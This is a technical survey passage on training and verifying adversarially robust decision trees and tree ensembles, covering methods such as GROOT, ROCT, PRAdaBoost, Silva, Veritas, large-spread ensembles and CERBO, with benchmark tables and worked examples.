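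Users can set a separate range of changes for each feature or allow changes in only one direction. They can also limit attacks to one class, as in spam filtering, where the sender of an honest email has no reason to make it look like spam. Another setting specifies the share of attackers who try to evade the model.

Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on 14 tabular datasets at ε = 0.1. The average robust accuracy (100% minus the exact robust error) was 76.9% for GROOT, 76.6% for Treant, 74.9% for the four-case score and 55.9% for ordinary trees. GROOT ran about a hundred times faster than Treant but no faster than the four-case score, which Vos and Verwer had implemented in the same codebase.

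### How much robustness a dataset allows

These averages depend heavily on ε. The 2020 paper does not mention rescaling the features, and an ordinary tree kept 72.0% accuracy on the diabetes data under attack at ε = 0.1. When Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples*, scaled all features to between 0 and 1, an ordinary tree kept only 28.6% at ε = 0.09. The most likely explanation is that the earlier ε was in raw units, so that 0.1 meant, for example, a tenth of a year of age. A summary by Vos and Verwer (2021) instead used 10% of each feature's range, which was too large. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, write that the ε values in the published GROOT experiments left models little room to improve on always predicting the larger class.

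Their 2022 paper offers a way to see this in advance. If two points have different labels and their boxes of allowed perturbations overlap, no classifier can be robust at both, because it can give only one answer in the overlap. Four points on a single feature show how such conflicts add up:

| Point | Value | Label | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | − | 0.00 to 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.40 |
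| B | 0.25 | + | 0.15 to 0.35 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | − | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| D | 0.90 | + | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.20 |

At ε = 0.1, B conflicts with both A and C. Every classifier must fail on at least one point, and failing on B alone resolves both conflicts. The best possible robust accuracy is therefore 75%, which a stump with its threshold at 0.65 reaches. At ε = 0.3, C also conflicts with D. The pairs A–B and C–D share no point, and each forces at least one error, so the best possible robust accuracy is 50%, which a classifier that always predicts "−" reaches.

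In general, one draws a graph with an edge for every conflict and looks for a matching, a set of edges that share no points. If the largest matching has $M$ edges, at least $M$ of the $n$ points must be errors, so robust accuracy is at most $1 - M/n$. Because every edge joins a negative point to a positive one, a theorem by Dénes Kőnig shows that removing some set of $M$ points eliminates all the conflicts. Some classifier is then robust at all the remaining points, so the bound is the optimum for the original $n$ points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had used the same idea in 2018 to train nearest-neighbour classifiers.

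The bound applies only to the points in the graph, and the classifier that reaches it may do badly on new data. It also gives little information when points lie far apart. At ε = 0.1 it is still 100% for cylinder-bands, a dataset on printing faults, while for a dataset on blood donors it has fallen to the share of points in the larger class. Vos and Verwer therefore chose three values of ε for each dataset, where the bound had fallen 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to that share. These were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for the blood donors, and 0.23, 0.28 and 0.45 for cylinder-bands.

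### Optimal trees

The matching bound applies to every possible classifier, so it does not show how well a small tree can do. Greedy training can do much worse than the best small tree. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is high, no single split looks useful, and GROOT and Treant can do no better than guess. Vos and Verwer's method, ROCT, optimises all the splits and leaf labels together.

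Training against an attacker normally means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Counting errors instead of using a smooth loss removes the inner problem, because a point is an error exactly when some leaf within reach has the wrong label. For each point $i$ and split $m$, ROCT uses one yes-or-no variable for whether the point can go left ($s_{im0}$) and another for whether it can go right ($s_{im1}$). Near a threshold, both can be true. For each leaf $t$ with label $c_t$, a constraint then marks the errors:

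$$\bigwedge_{m \in A_l(t)} s_{im0} \;\wedge \bigwedge_{m \in A_r(t)} s_{im1} \;\wedge\; (c_t \ne y_i) \;\Rightarrow\; e_i.$$

The sets $A_l(t)$ and $A_r(t)$ contain the splits at which the path to the leaf turns left and right, respectively. The solver chooses the features, thresholds and leaf labels that minimise $\sum_i e_i$. Vos and Verwer wrote this both as a mixed-integer program and as a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem, in which some logical rules must hold and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can. Each point has one optional rule, which is satisfied if the point is not an error. In a short summary of the work, Vos and Verwer (2022) add that conflicts between points can speed up the search, since the solver can assume at least one error in every conflicting pair.

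The number of constraints doubles with each level of depth and grows with the number of points. Solving time can be exponential in the problem size. The eight test datasets had 277 to 6,497 points and 3 to 37 features. The solver proved depth-2 trees optimal on six of them and depth-4 trees on only a few.

A solver can also stop early and return its best tree so far. With half an hour per tree, the best version of ROCT reached an average robust accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 72.6% for GROOT, 69.2% for Treant, and 38.8% for ordinary trees. Treant often ran out of time. The best version of ROCT started its search from GROOT's tree, so the search added 0.9 points. The standard errors were about 1.5 points, though they mostly reflect differences between datasets.

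Some of the test problems left little room for improvement. On diabetes, GROOT and all the listed versions of ROCT scored 64.9% at every ε, the same as always predicting the larger class. A better model may have been possible at the smallest ε, 0.05, where Andriushchenko and Hein's single-threshold model had a robust accuracy of 68.2%, though on a different test set of the same size.

Optimal trees also serve as a benchmark for greedy ones. On the training data, GROOT's robust accuracy was at least 92% of the optimum in all cases but one, where it was about 87%. Greedy splitting seems to lose little robust accuracy on real data, but the comparison covers only trees small enough for the solver to prove optimal.

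Exact training of ordinary trees has the same difficulty with depth. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reports that most leading methods do not get beyond depth three in practice. Its algorithm is at least ten times faster than earlier ones, but it does not consider attackers. Adapting it would not be straightforward. Dynamic programming builds a large tree from the best smaller ones, which works if the errors on the two sides of a split add up. An attacker can move a point near the threshold to either side, and the point counts as only one error even if both subtrees misclassify it, so the best left subtree depends on the right one.

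### Relabelling the leaves

Much of this difficulty disappears if the splits are fixed. Vos and Verwer's relabelling method takes a finished tree and changes only the leaf labels. It connects two training points of different classes if an attacker could move both to the same leaf, then uses matching to find the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no connected pair. It labels a leaf "−" if a remaining negative point can reach it, and "+" otherwise. Since remaining points of different classes can't reach the same leaf, the tree classifies all of them correctly even under attack.

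For a given set of splits, this labelling has the highest possible robust accuracy on the training data. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves and therefore over four billion labellings, but the method takes only polynomial time. Vos and Verwer tested it on ten tabular datasets, and the table gives the average robust accuracy in per cent. The ensembles had 100 trees.

| Model | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
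|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, depth 5 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| GROOT tree, depth 5 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Boosted trees | 55.7 | 75.0 |
| Random forest | 61.2 | 76.0 |
| GROOT forest | 73.7 | 79.9 |

The gain for GROOT supports the suspicion that sending each point to only one child produces badly labelled leaves. In an ensemble, the labels are optimal for each tree by itself, but not for the combined vote.

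Some of the largest gains from relabelling have a trivial cause. On a chemical biodegradation dataset, relabelling raised the random forest's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 66.3% but cut its ordinary accuracy from 86.8% to 66.3%. The larger class makes up 66% of the data, so the relabelled forest almost certainly predicts the same class for every chemical. On wine quality, the relabelled forest reached a robust accuracy of 48.2%, below the roughly 63% that always predicting the larger class would give. Relabelling can remove fragile regions, but it cannot move a tree's thresholds to safer places. The relabelled GROOT forest did better on the biodegradation data, with a robust accuracy of 78.1%.

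One can also use the size of the matching to choose the splits. This produced single trees about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees, but training on 2,000 points took more than an hour.

### A fast search that counts errors

*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) minimises the same count of errors as ROCT, but one split at a time. For each training point, the algorithm stores the number of wrongly labelled leaves that a perturbation can move it into. When considering how to split a leaf, it uses this number to identify points that are already errors because of some other leaf. It ignores these points, since no split of the current leaf can correct them.

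The other points that can reach the leaf fall into six groups, depending on their label and on whether they can go only left, only right or both ways. The group sizes determine the number of errors for each way of labelling the two new leaves. If the left leaf gets "−" and the right one "+", for example, the errors are the positive points that can go only left, the negative points that can go only right, and all the points that can go both ways. As the threshold moves through the sorted list of up to $3n$ candidates, each move changes the group of one point. Checking all the thresholds for one feature therefore takes $O(n \log n)$ time, compared with $O(n^2)$ for the 2019 training on the tree-wise bound.

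The algorithm splits a leaf only if doing so reduces the total number of errors, so robust error on the training data never rises as the tree grows. It sometimes rose with GROOT and the four-case method. Guo and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case Gini impurity amounts to minimising a lower bound on the robust squared loss. Gini scoring places each point in a single leaf after the attack, while the true loss uses the worst leaf the point can reach. They call methods without this flaw "provably robust". The term describes the training objective, since the robustness of any finished tree, including one trained with GROOT, can be checked exactly in one pass over its leaves.

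Counting errors has its own drawback, because it can make the algorithm reject useful splits. Suppose a leaf holds 80 negative and 20 positive points, all far from any threshold, and a split sends 50 of the negative points to one side and all other points to the other. Both sides still have a negative majority, so the number of errors stays at 20 and the algorithm rejects the split. But the split would lower the Gini impurity, and a later split might then separate the remaining 30 negative points from the positive ones.

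Guo and colleagues tested single trees on 18 two-class problems, half of which involved distinguishing two classes of images. Average robust accuracy was 78.0% for their method, 75.0% for a tree trained on Andriushchenko and Hein's loss, 73.4% for ROCT, 72.3% for GROOT and 65.3% for the four-case method. ROCT was limited to 30 minutes per tree and a depth of 4, on problems with up to 15,170 data points or 3,072 features, so its result reflects the time limit more than the value of optimal trees. Treant finished within 12 hours on only five of the datasets.

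### The boosting variant

The same search also trains the trees of PRAdaBoost, a robust version of AdaBoost. Like AdaBoost, PRAdaBoost reweights the training points after each tree. It multiplies a point's weight by $e^{\alpha_t}$ if an attacker can make the new tree misclassify the point, and by $e^{-\alpha_t}$ otherwise, where $\alpha_t$ is the tree's weight in the vote. Because the attacker may use a different perturbation against each tree, the total weight is an upper bound on the robust exponential loss, like the tree-wise bound of 2019.

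Let $r_t$ be the weighted share of points on which an attacker can make tree $t$ wrong. Guo and colleagues prove that after $T$ trees, if every $r_t$ is below one half,

$$\text{robust training error} \;\le\; \exp\Big(-2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\tfrac{1}{2} - r_t\big)^2\Big).$$

If $r_t$ were always 0.4, the bound would be 13.5% after 100 trees and 0.25% after 300. But the condition can't hold forever when training points conflict. In the four-point example at ε = 0.1, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%, so the sum in the formula can't exceed about 0.69. Trees with $r_t = 0.4$ would reach this limit after 69 rounds, and the search could then find no more trees that good, however long it ran.

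On the same 18 problems, PRAdaBoost reached an average robust accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 74.9% for GROOT forests, 67.0% for forests of four-case trees and 55.0% for four-case boosting. Its ensemble of 100 trees averaged only 1.2 points higher than the single tree from the same search, although the gain was 4.8 points on the digits 2 and 6.

Guo and colleagues report that PRAdaBoost had nine wins, seven ties and two losses against the boosted trees of Andriushchenko and Hein. Three of the wins are on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the 2019 method did not finish within 12 hours. On the other 15 problems, PRAdaBoost averaged 81.3% and the 2019 method 80.3%, so the main advantage of PRAdaBoost is speed. It was about ten times faster. The speedup is much smaller than one might expect from the formulas, since for 12,000 points $n^2$ is nearly 900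 times $n \log_2 n$.

### Comparing the whole process

Besides training a robust ensemble, someone has to choose ε and check the finished model. Gerlach and colleagues measured all three steps for eight kinds of ensemble on six tabular datasets. They repeated each experiment seven times and tuned each method for both ordinary and robust accuracy.

They chose ε by attacking an ordinary random forest. If a forest has accuracy $\text{Acc}$ and robust accuracy $\text{RAcc}(\varepsilon)$, then

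$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{RAcc}(\varepsilon)}{\text{Acc}}$$

is the share of its correct predictions that an attacker can overturn. A search adjusts ε until η is about 10%, on the reasoning that detectors would catch larger changes. The results ranged from 0.06 for a German credit dataset to 0.00015 for card fraud. Unlike the matching bound, this choice depends on a particular model. On wine and ionosphere (a set of radar signals), η for the forests in the main comparison was close to the target. On the fraud data, their accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is an η of 87%, and Gerlach and colleagues do not explain the difference.

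The table gives median robust accuracy (%) and training time for two of the datasets. The boosted stumps are those of Andriushchenko and Hein.

| Method | Ionosphere, accuracy | Ionosphere, time | Card fraud, accuracy | Card fraud, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 83 | 0.15 s | 10 | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary boosting | 80 | 0.19 s | 3 | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 92 | 0.53 s | 76 | 2.5 s |
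| Four-case forest | 88 | 0.28 s | 73 | 2.2 s |
| Four-case boosting | 80 | 0.29 s | 41 | 3.1 s |
| Treant forest | 88 | 48 min | – | – |
| Boosted stumps | 90 | 36 s | 78 | 47 min |

This agrees with earlier findings that GROOT is fast and robust, that Treant is very slow, and that the boosted stumps are robust but take far longer to train than GROOT. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that four-case boosting did not improve robustness and say they do not know why, but in their results it was at least as robust as ordinary boosting on all six datasets, and far more robust on card fraud. Four-case boosting still fell well short of the other robust methods on card fraud and on a malware dataset, even though the same score worked well in forests.

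For GROOT and four-case forests, checking took 10 to 100 times as long as training. Gerlach and colleagues did the checking with a mixed-integer program and the open-source solver SCIP. In their tests on ordinary forests with 5 to 125 trees of depth 3 to 9, the checking time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Deeper trees tended to lower the value of ε that the search found on the larger datasets, but more trees hardly changed it. A tenth of the trees might therefore be enough for choosing ε, which would cut the checking time by a factor of between ten and more than a thousand.

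Boosted ensembles were usually about ten times faster to verify than forests. Size may explain part of the difference, because tuning set the depth and number of trees separately for each method. Boosted stumps did not need the solver, since sorting their thresholds gives the exact answer. Tuning the forests required verifying them again for every setting, so verification time limited how many settings Gerlach and colleagues could test.

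## Faster verifiers and ensembles built to be verified (2020–2026)

Gerlach and colleagues checked their forests with a general-purpose solver, which treats an ensemble as a list of constraints. Several verifiers written for trees have appeared since 2020, and these can work directly with the leaves' boxes. Other researchers changed the ensemble so that the simplest check gives the exact answer.

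### Silva: running the ensemble on a whole box

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used a software-checking technique that runs a program on a description of many inputs at once. Their tool, Silva, describes the inputs with a box. It finds every leaf in each tree that overlaps the box and uses those leaves' scores to compute a range for each class. Suppose the ranges for four classes are 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The third class always scores at least 5, so the second and fourth can never win, but the first still might. If only one class can win, the prediction is stable.

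If several are left, Silva divides the box into smaller ones. A split on a single feature cuts a box into two boxes without approximation, so repeated splitting loses no precision. Once a box lies inside one leaf of every tree, its scores are exact. The method is therefore complete for ℓ∞ perturbations. With enough time and memory, it either proves stability or returns a box in which every point is a successful attack. A split such as $x_1 - x_2 \le 3$ would cut a box diagonally, and Ranzato and Zanella suggest octagons for that case.

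Verifiers sometimes run out of time or memory. In their work on verifiable learning, Calzavara and colleagues ran Silva on a random forest of 101 depth-6 trees that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, at ε = 0.015. With a limit of one second per image, Silva left 434 of about 4,200 test images undecided. Raising the limit to one minute reduced this to 190, and three minutes reduced it to 166, but a ten-minute limit settled none of the remaining images.

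### Veritas: a search that can stop at any time

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, wanted a verifier that gives useful bounds even when it has to stop early. Their tool, Veritas, builds up a combination of leaves one tree at a time. For a combination $S$ with one leaf from each of the first $j$ trees, the lowest margin it could still lead to is at least

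$$\sum_{t \le j} y\,v_t \;+\; \sum_{t > j} \min\{\, y\,v : v \text{ is the value of a leaf of tree } t \text{ that overlaps } S \,\},$$

where $v_t$ is the value of the leaf already chosen in tree $t$. Veritas always extends the combination for which this number is lowest. The lowest number on its list is a valid lower bound on the worst-case margin at every moment, and the first complete combination to reach the front of the list gives the exact answer.

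In the earlier example of two trees that contradict each other, the search starts from the tree-wise bound of −1.5 and tries the three reachable leaves of the first tree. The leaf with value −1 requires $x_2$ to be above 0.3, where the second tree returns +1.5, so the sum is 0.5. With either of the two leaves with value +1, the second tree can return −0.5, so the lowest sum is again 0.5. After one step, the bound has risen to 0.5, the true worst-case margin.

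A second version of the search gives less weight to the trees it has not yet processed, so it reaches complete combinations sooner. Each complete combination is a real attack, though not always the worst one, so it gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the tree-merging method of Chen and colleagues on a model of the ten MNIST digits with 50 trees of depth 5. They searched for the largest certifiable radius 1,260 times, in ten steps each, with a limit of 10 seconds and 4 GB of memory per step. Veritas gave a tighter bound in every step, but this changed the final radius in only 15.5% of the searches. Merging therefore usually found the same radius but could not prove it optimal, whereas Veritas could in 99% of cases. In 59% of the steps, Veritas reached the merging method's final bound more than a thousand times faster.

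Robustness is one of the easier questions because a small perturbation box rules out most leaves from the start. Devos and colleagues therefore also searched for an ensemble's highest output over much larger regions. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and each problem was allowed 30 seconds. Veritas found the exact answer to three to five times as many of these problems as merging did.

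### When the attacker wants a particular class

Most verifiers handle only two classes. For more classes, they subtract one class's score from another's and check each pair separately. In Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, a forest of three trees shows what can go wrong. Each leaf holds a count for each of the classes 0, 1 and 2, and the class with the highest total wins. For a person aged 32 with a BMI of 20, the totals depend on height:

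| Height | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 201 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 1 |

No input gets the prediction 0, because class 0 beats class 1 only for people shorter than 200 and beats class 2 only for people of 200 or taller. Comparing class 0 with each rival separately makes an attack targeting class 0 seem possible, since class 0 beats class 1 in the first row and class 2 in the second.

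Devos and colleagues therefore extended Veritas to follow all the classes in one search. For each partial combination, the new version adds up the highest scores the target class can still get and the lowest scores each other class can still get. It then subtracts the largest of the other classes' totals from the target's total. They report that checking pairs of classes gives wrong results 7% to 30% of the time on benchmark datasets.

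The counterexample affects only attacks that aim for a chosen class, and the errors there are false alarms. A proof of safety from a single pair is still valid, because a target class that can never beat one other class can never win. Ordinary robustness is not affected, because the prediction is wrong whenever any class overtakes the true one, even if a third class wins. The earlier multiclass certificates therefore remain valid.

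### Keeping the trees' thresholds apart

The problem all these verifiers solve is still NP-hard in general. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this hardness by restricting the ensemble to be large-spread, meaning that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within the same tree can be arbitrarily close together.

For such an ensemble, the tree-wise bound equals the exact worst-case margin under ℓ∞. The proof takes three steps:

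1. On feature $k$, the attacker can reach the values from $x_k - \varepsilon$ to $x_k + \varepsilon$. This interval has length 2ε, so it cannot contain thresholds from two different trees. Each feature can therefore affect the path in at most one tree.
2. Take the worst perturbation for each tree separately, and undo its changes to all features that cannot affect that tree. The tree still returns the same value, because those changes crossed none of its thresholds.
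3. The remaining changes for different trees involve different features, so the attacker can make them all at once. No feature moves by more than ε, and every tree ends in its worst leaf.

The attacker can therefore reach the sum of the trees' worst outputs, which is the tree-wise bound. No attack can push the ensemble's output below that sum, so it is the exact minimum. In the two-tree example, the first tree splits $x_2$ at 0.3 and the second at 0.1, so the pair is large-spread only for ε below 0.1. At ε = 0.2 the pair is not large-spread, and the bound was 2 too low.

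When the trees decide by majority vote, a verifier under ℓ∞ counts each tree that some allowed perturbation can make wrong. In an ensemble of 101 trees, an attacker must make at least 51 vote against the true class, so the prediction is robust if the count is at most 50.

The large-spread condition also helps verify votes under other norms. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change that makes it wrong. It then sorts the trees by the size of this change and combines the 51 smallest changes. Their ℓ1 sizes add up because the changes use different features, and sorting works because every vote counts the same. The check takes $O(N + m \log m)$ steps for $N$ nodes and $m$ trees.

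### How many trees can share a feature

The condition limits how often an ensemble can use its best features. Suppose that features run from 0 to 1 and that $m$ trees each put a threshold on the same feature. The $m - 1$ gaps between these thresholds are all wider than 2ε and have to fit into a length of 1, so

$$(m-1) \cdot 2\varepsilon < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m < 1 + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

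At most 2 trees can use the same feature at ε = 0.3, 16 at ε = 8/255, and 10 at ε = 0.05, the radius that Andriushchenko and Hein used for the diabetes data. That dataset has eight features, so the ensemble can have at most 80 tree-feature pairs, enough for 20 trees that use four features each.

The practical limit at large radii is tighter. At ε = 0.3, only thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 leave safe points on both sides. No two thresholds in that range are more than 0.6 apart, so only one tree can usefully split on each pixel of a digit image. A tree of depth 4 has up to 15 splits, so if every split used a different pixel, the 784 pixels would be enough for 52 trees. Many of those pixels are at the edges of the image and are nearly always blank.

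### Pruning a forest, or boosting with forbidden thresholds

Calzavara and colleagues first considered training an ordinary forest and keeping only a subset of trees that together satisfy the condition. Finding such a subset of a given size is NP-hard. The approach also failed in practice because any two trees in their forests violated the condition, as the trees relied on the same few important features, often with the same thresholds.

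Their algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well. It trains two to six times as many trees as it needs, starts from one at random, and repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features. Wherever two thresholds are too close, it moves them apart, each by a random amount between 0.5ε and 1.5ε. A move can create new conflicts, so the algorithm repeats this for up to 100 or 500 rounds and drops the tree if conflicts remain. The leaves keep their labels, although the points that reach them may change. For large forests, dividing the features into groups and training part of the forest on each group can help, since trees from different groups can never conflict.

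*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* builds the condition into LightGBM instead. Once a tree uses a threshold, the modified program excludes thresholds within 2ε of it on the same feature from all later trees. The program chooses the later trees' splits and leaf values under this restriction, so these trees can correct the errors of earlier ones. Boosting may have to stop early if no permitted splits are left.

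### Accuracy and robustness

The table gives results in per cent at the largest ℓ∞ radius in each main comparison. The forests have 101 trees of depth 6. REWEMA is a malware dataset, and the clothing task is to tell T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST. A range means Silva reached its time limit on some inputs.

| Ensemble | Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary → large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
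|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | T-shirts versus dresses | 0.015 | 96 → 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| Forest | MNIST 2 versus 6 | 0.015 | 99 → 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Forest | REWEMA | 0.015 | 98 → 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Forest | webspam | 0.0006 | 94 → 85 | 81 | 82 |
| Boosted | T-shirts versus dresses | 0.015 | 97 → 97 | 47–89 | 88 |
| Boosted | MNIST 2 versus 6 | 0.03 | 99 → 99 | 75–95 | 97 |
| Boosted | webspam | 0.0008 | 99 → 99 | 61–97 | 96 |

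The condition reduced the forests' accuracy mainly on the two security datasets, by 9 or 10 points. Boosting removed this loss on webspam. The boosted ensemble had an accuracy of 97% and a robust accuracy of 96% there, even at the same size and radius as the large-spread forest (101 trees and ε = 0.0006).

Robust accuracy rose for all four forests, although training did not optimize for it. When many trees share a threshold, one small change to an input can alter all their outputs at once, and spacing the thresholds apart prevents this. The evidence is weaker for the boosted ensembles. On the clothing and webspam data, the large-spread result falls within the range for the ordinary model, so the comparison does not show which is more robust.

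The radii are also small. On the digits 2 and 6, the large-spread boosted ensemble had a robust error of 3% at ε = 0.03. Andriushchenko and Hein's depth-4 trees, trained using the tree-wise bound, had a certified error of 4.1% on the same digits at ε = 0.3, ten times the radius, though on a different test set. The bound was already nearly exact for those trees. Wide spacing between thresholds guarantees that the bound is exact for every input, but does little to keep the thresholds away from the data.

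*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* suggests combining its method with robust training. If the thresholds satisfied the condition, minimising the tree-wise bound would minimise the exact robust loss, which has so far been possible only for stumps.

### Checking times

For the digit forests at ε = 0.015, Silva took 14,448 seconds to process the whole test set, used up to 64 GB of memory, and left 190 images undecided with a limit of one minute per image. The check for the large-spread forest took 129 seconds, used 0.03 GB, and decided every image.

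For boosted ensembles under ℓ∞, the exact check visits each node once. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* compared its running time on 500 inputs per dataset with Silva's on ordinary ensembles of the same size. At the largest radius, the check took 4 seconds on the clothing data and Silva took 3,448. On webspam, they took 4 and 2,142 seconds. On the digits, Silva was just as fast at the two larger radii and much faster at the smallest, where it took 1 second and the check took 13. The paper does not clearly explain the result on the digits.

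Under other norms, the features again share a budget and the trees' outputs differ in size, so sorting no longer works. The verifier instead fills in a knapsack table with one row per tree and one column per step of the budget. The attacker can pick at most one of the leaves within reach in each tree. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the verifier may have to round the distances in the attacker's favour, as Wang and colleagues did for stumps. On webspam, the ℓ0 check took 2 seconds, while a mixed-integer program took 902 seconds.

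The paper's theorem that the problem stays NP-hard under such norms also includes ℓ0, which cannot be right unless P = NP. An ℓ0 budget is a number of features, so the table never needs more columns than there are features and can be filled in in polynomial time. The large-spread condition is also much stricter under ℓ0. Two different thresholds always count as one unit apart, so no two trees may share a feature. This restriction reduced accuracy on webspam from 99% to 96%.

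### Certifying that a decision can change

The same boxes can be used for the opposite problem of finding recourse, a feasible change that would reverse a model's decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change to get approved. A proof of recourse needs only one change that works, whereas a robustness proof has to cover every allowed change.

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains boosted trees to offer recourse to a requested share of rejected people. It measures the effort of a change as the total number of percentiles the person moves across all features. A budget of 0.2 allows a move of 20 percentiles on one feature or 10 on each of two. Some features cannot change, and others can change in only one direction.

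An earlier method, RABIT, trains on a tree-wise bound that sums each tree's worst output within reach. This bound can never certify recourse for a rejected person. The person can always change nothing, which leaves the score negative, so the lowest score within reach is negative too. Summing each tree's best output would not work either, because the best outputs of different trees may require contradictory changes.

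CERBO keeps a box and a running total, called the credit, for each person. The credit is a proved lower bound on the ensemble's score for every change within the person's budget that ends inside the box. At each new tree, CERBO discards any side of the root split that the person cannot reach from within the box on that budget. For each remaining side, it finds the lowest leaf value still within reach, and it picks the side where this value is higher. It shrinks the box to that side and adds the value to the credit. If the credit is positive after the last tree, the move into the box that uses the least budget is within the person's limit, and the model approves it.

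Suppose an ensemble has ten stumps that each return −0.1 if income is below 0.5 and +0.1 otherwise. A person with income 0.4 who can raise it to 0.6 has a score of −1, and the worst-case bound is also −1. CERBO commits to the upper side at the first stump, where the other nine also return +0.1, so the credit ends at +1. This resembles following one branch of the search in Veritas without backtracking. It therefore takes about a millisecond per person, but it can miss recourse that exists.

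These certificates also let the training algorithm measure, after adding each tree, the share of rejected people who have proven recourse. The algorithm gives recourse more weight in the next tree if that share is below the requested rate and less weight if it is above. Before deployment, Hossain and colleagues test several candidate models on people not used in training. They keep the most accurate model whose recourse rate still meets the requirement after a statistical allowance for chance. In simulated deployments on six datasets with two budgets each, they could guarantee recourse to 70% of rejected people in 11 of the 12 settings, compared with 2 for RABIT. They allowed 10% of these guarantees to fail, and 0.4% did. The guarantee applies to the share of people with recourse, not to any particular person, and assumes that later applicants resemble the test group.

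The certificates are more useful during training than afterwards. In an exact check of the CERBO models, 79% of rejected people had recourse. A heuristic search found it for 77%, and the certificates proved it for 57%. Training with the boxes and a fixed weight on recourse improved the trade-off between recourse and accuracy in four of eight settings and worsened it in the other four. Adding the adjustment after each tree improved it in all eight. On synthetic data, the boxes did harm when the label depended on six or more changeable features, because the method fixes a direction in the first few trees and cannot change it later.

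## Certified error on images compared with neural networks (2019–2026)

Researchers who certify neural networks mostly test them on images. Andriushchenko and Hein consider their boosted trees better suited to tabular data, but they knew of no established tabular benchmark for certified networks, so they compared the two on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each has ten classes and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers.

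### From two classes to ten

Andriushchenko and Hein trained the trees one-versus-all. Boosting builds one ensemble $F_c$ for each class $c$, which learns to give a positive score to images of that class and a negative score to all others. The highest of the ten scores decides the prediction. Without an attacker, the total loss is a sum of ten separate losses, so each ensemble can learn on its own. To keep the ensembles separate under attack, training uses the same bound as for multi-class stumps, which lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each class:

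$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{c} L\big(y_c F_c(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{c} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y_c F_c(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is +1 for the true class and −1 for the others.

Suppose an image belongs to class A, one of its pixels has brightness 0.5, and ε is 0.25. $F_A$ returns 1 if this pixel is below 0.7 and −0.5 otherwise. $F_B$ returns 0.5 if it is below 0.3 and −1 otherwise. Brightening the pixel can increase the loss of $F_A$, and darkening it can increase the loss of $F_B$, but a single attack cannot do both. With the exponential loss, an attack can raise the sum of the two losses to at most 2.02, while the bound, which adds the two worst cases, is 3.30.

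The training objective is also stricter than correct classification requires. After either attack, $F_A$ is still 0.5 higher than $F_B$, so the image keeps its correct label even though one of the two ensembles has the wrong sign.

As with stumps, certifying the finished model uses the difference between the true class's score and each other score. The tree-wise bound applies to each difference, but in the example it adds −0.5 and −0.5 and fails to certify an image whose predicted class no attacker can change. In the two-class problems, training penalised conflicts between trees that loosened the bound. Here it penalises only conflicts within a class, because boosting builds $F_A$ without using the thresholds in $F_B$.

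### The 2019 results

The trees for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had a maximum depth of 30 and at least 100 training examples in each leaf, and those for CIFAR-10 had a maximum depth of 4. The training data included copies of the images shifted by one pixel. Andriushchenko and Hein took the figures for convolutional networks from 2018 and 2019 papers, one by Wong and Kolter and the others led by Wong, Croce, Xiao, Dvijotham and Gowal. All errors are in per cent.

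| Dataset, ε | Model | Test error | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Network, Wong | 13.52 | 26.16 | 26.92 |
| | Network, Xiao | 2.67 | 7.95 | 19.32 |
| | Boosted trees | 2.68 | 12.46 | 12.46 |
| | Network, Gowal | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Network, Wong and Kolter | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |
| | Network, Croce | 14.50 | 26.60 | 30.70 |
| | Boosted trees | 14.15 | 23.17 | 23.17 |
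| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network, Xiao | 59.55 | 73.22 | 79.73 |
| | Network, Wong | 71.33 | – | 78.22 |
| | Boosted trees | 58.46 | 74.69 | 74.69 |
| | Network, Dvijotham | 59.38 | 67.68 | 70.79 |
| | Network, Gowal | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 |

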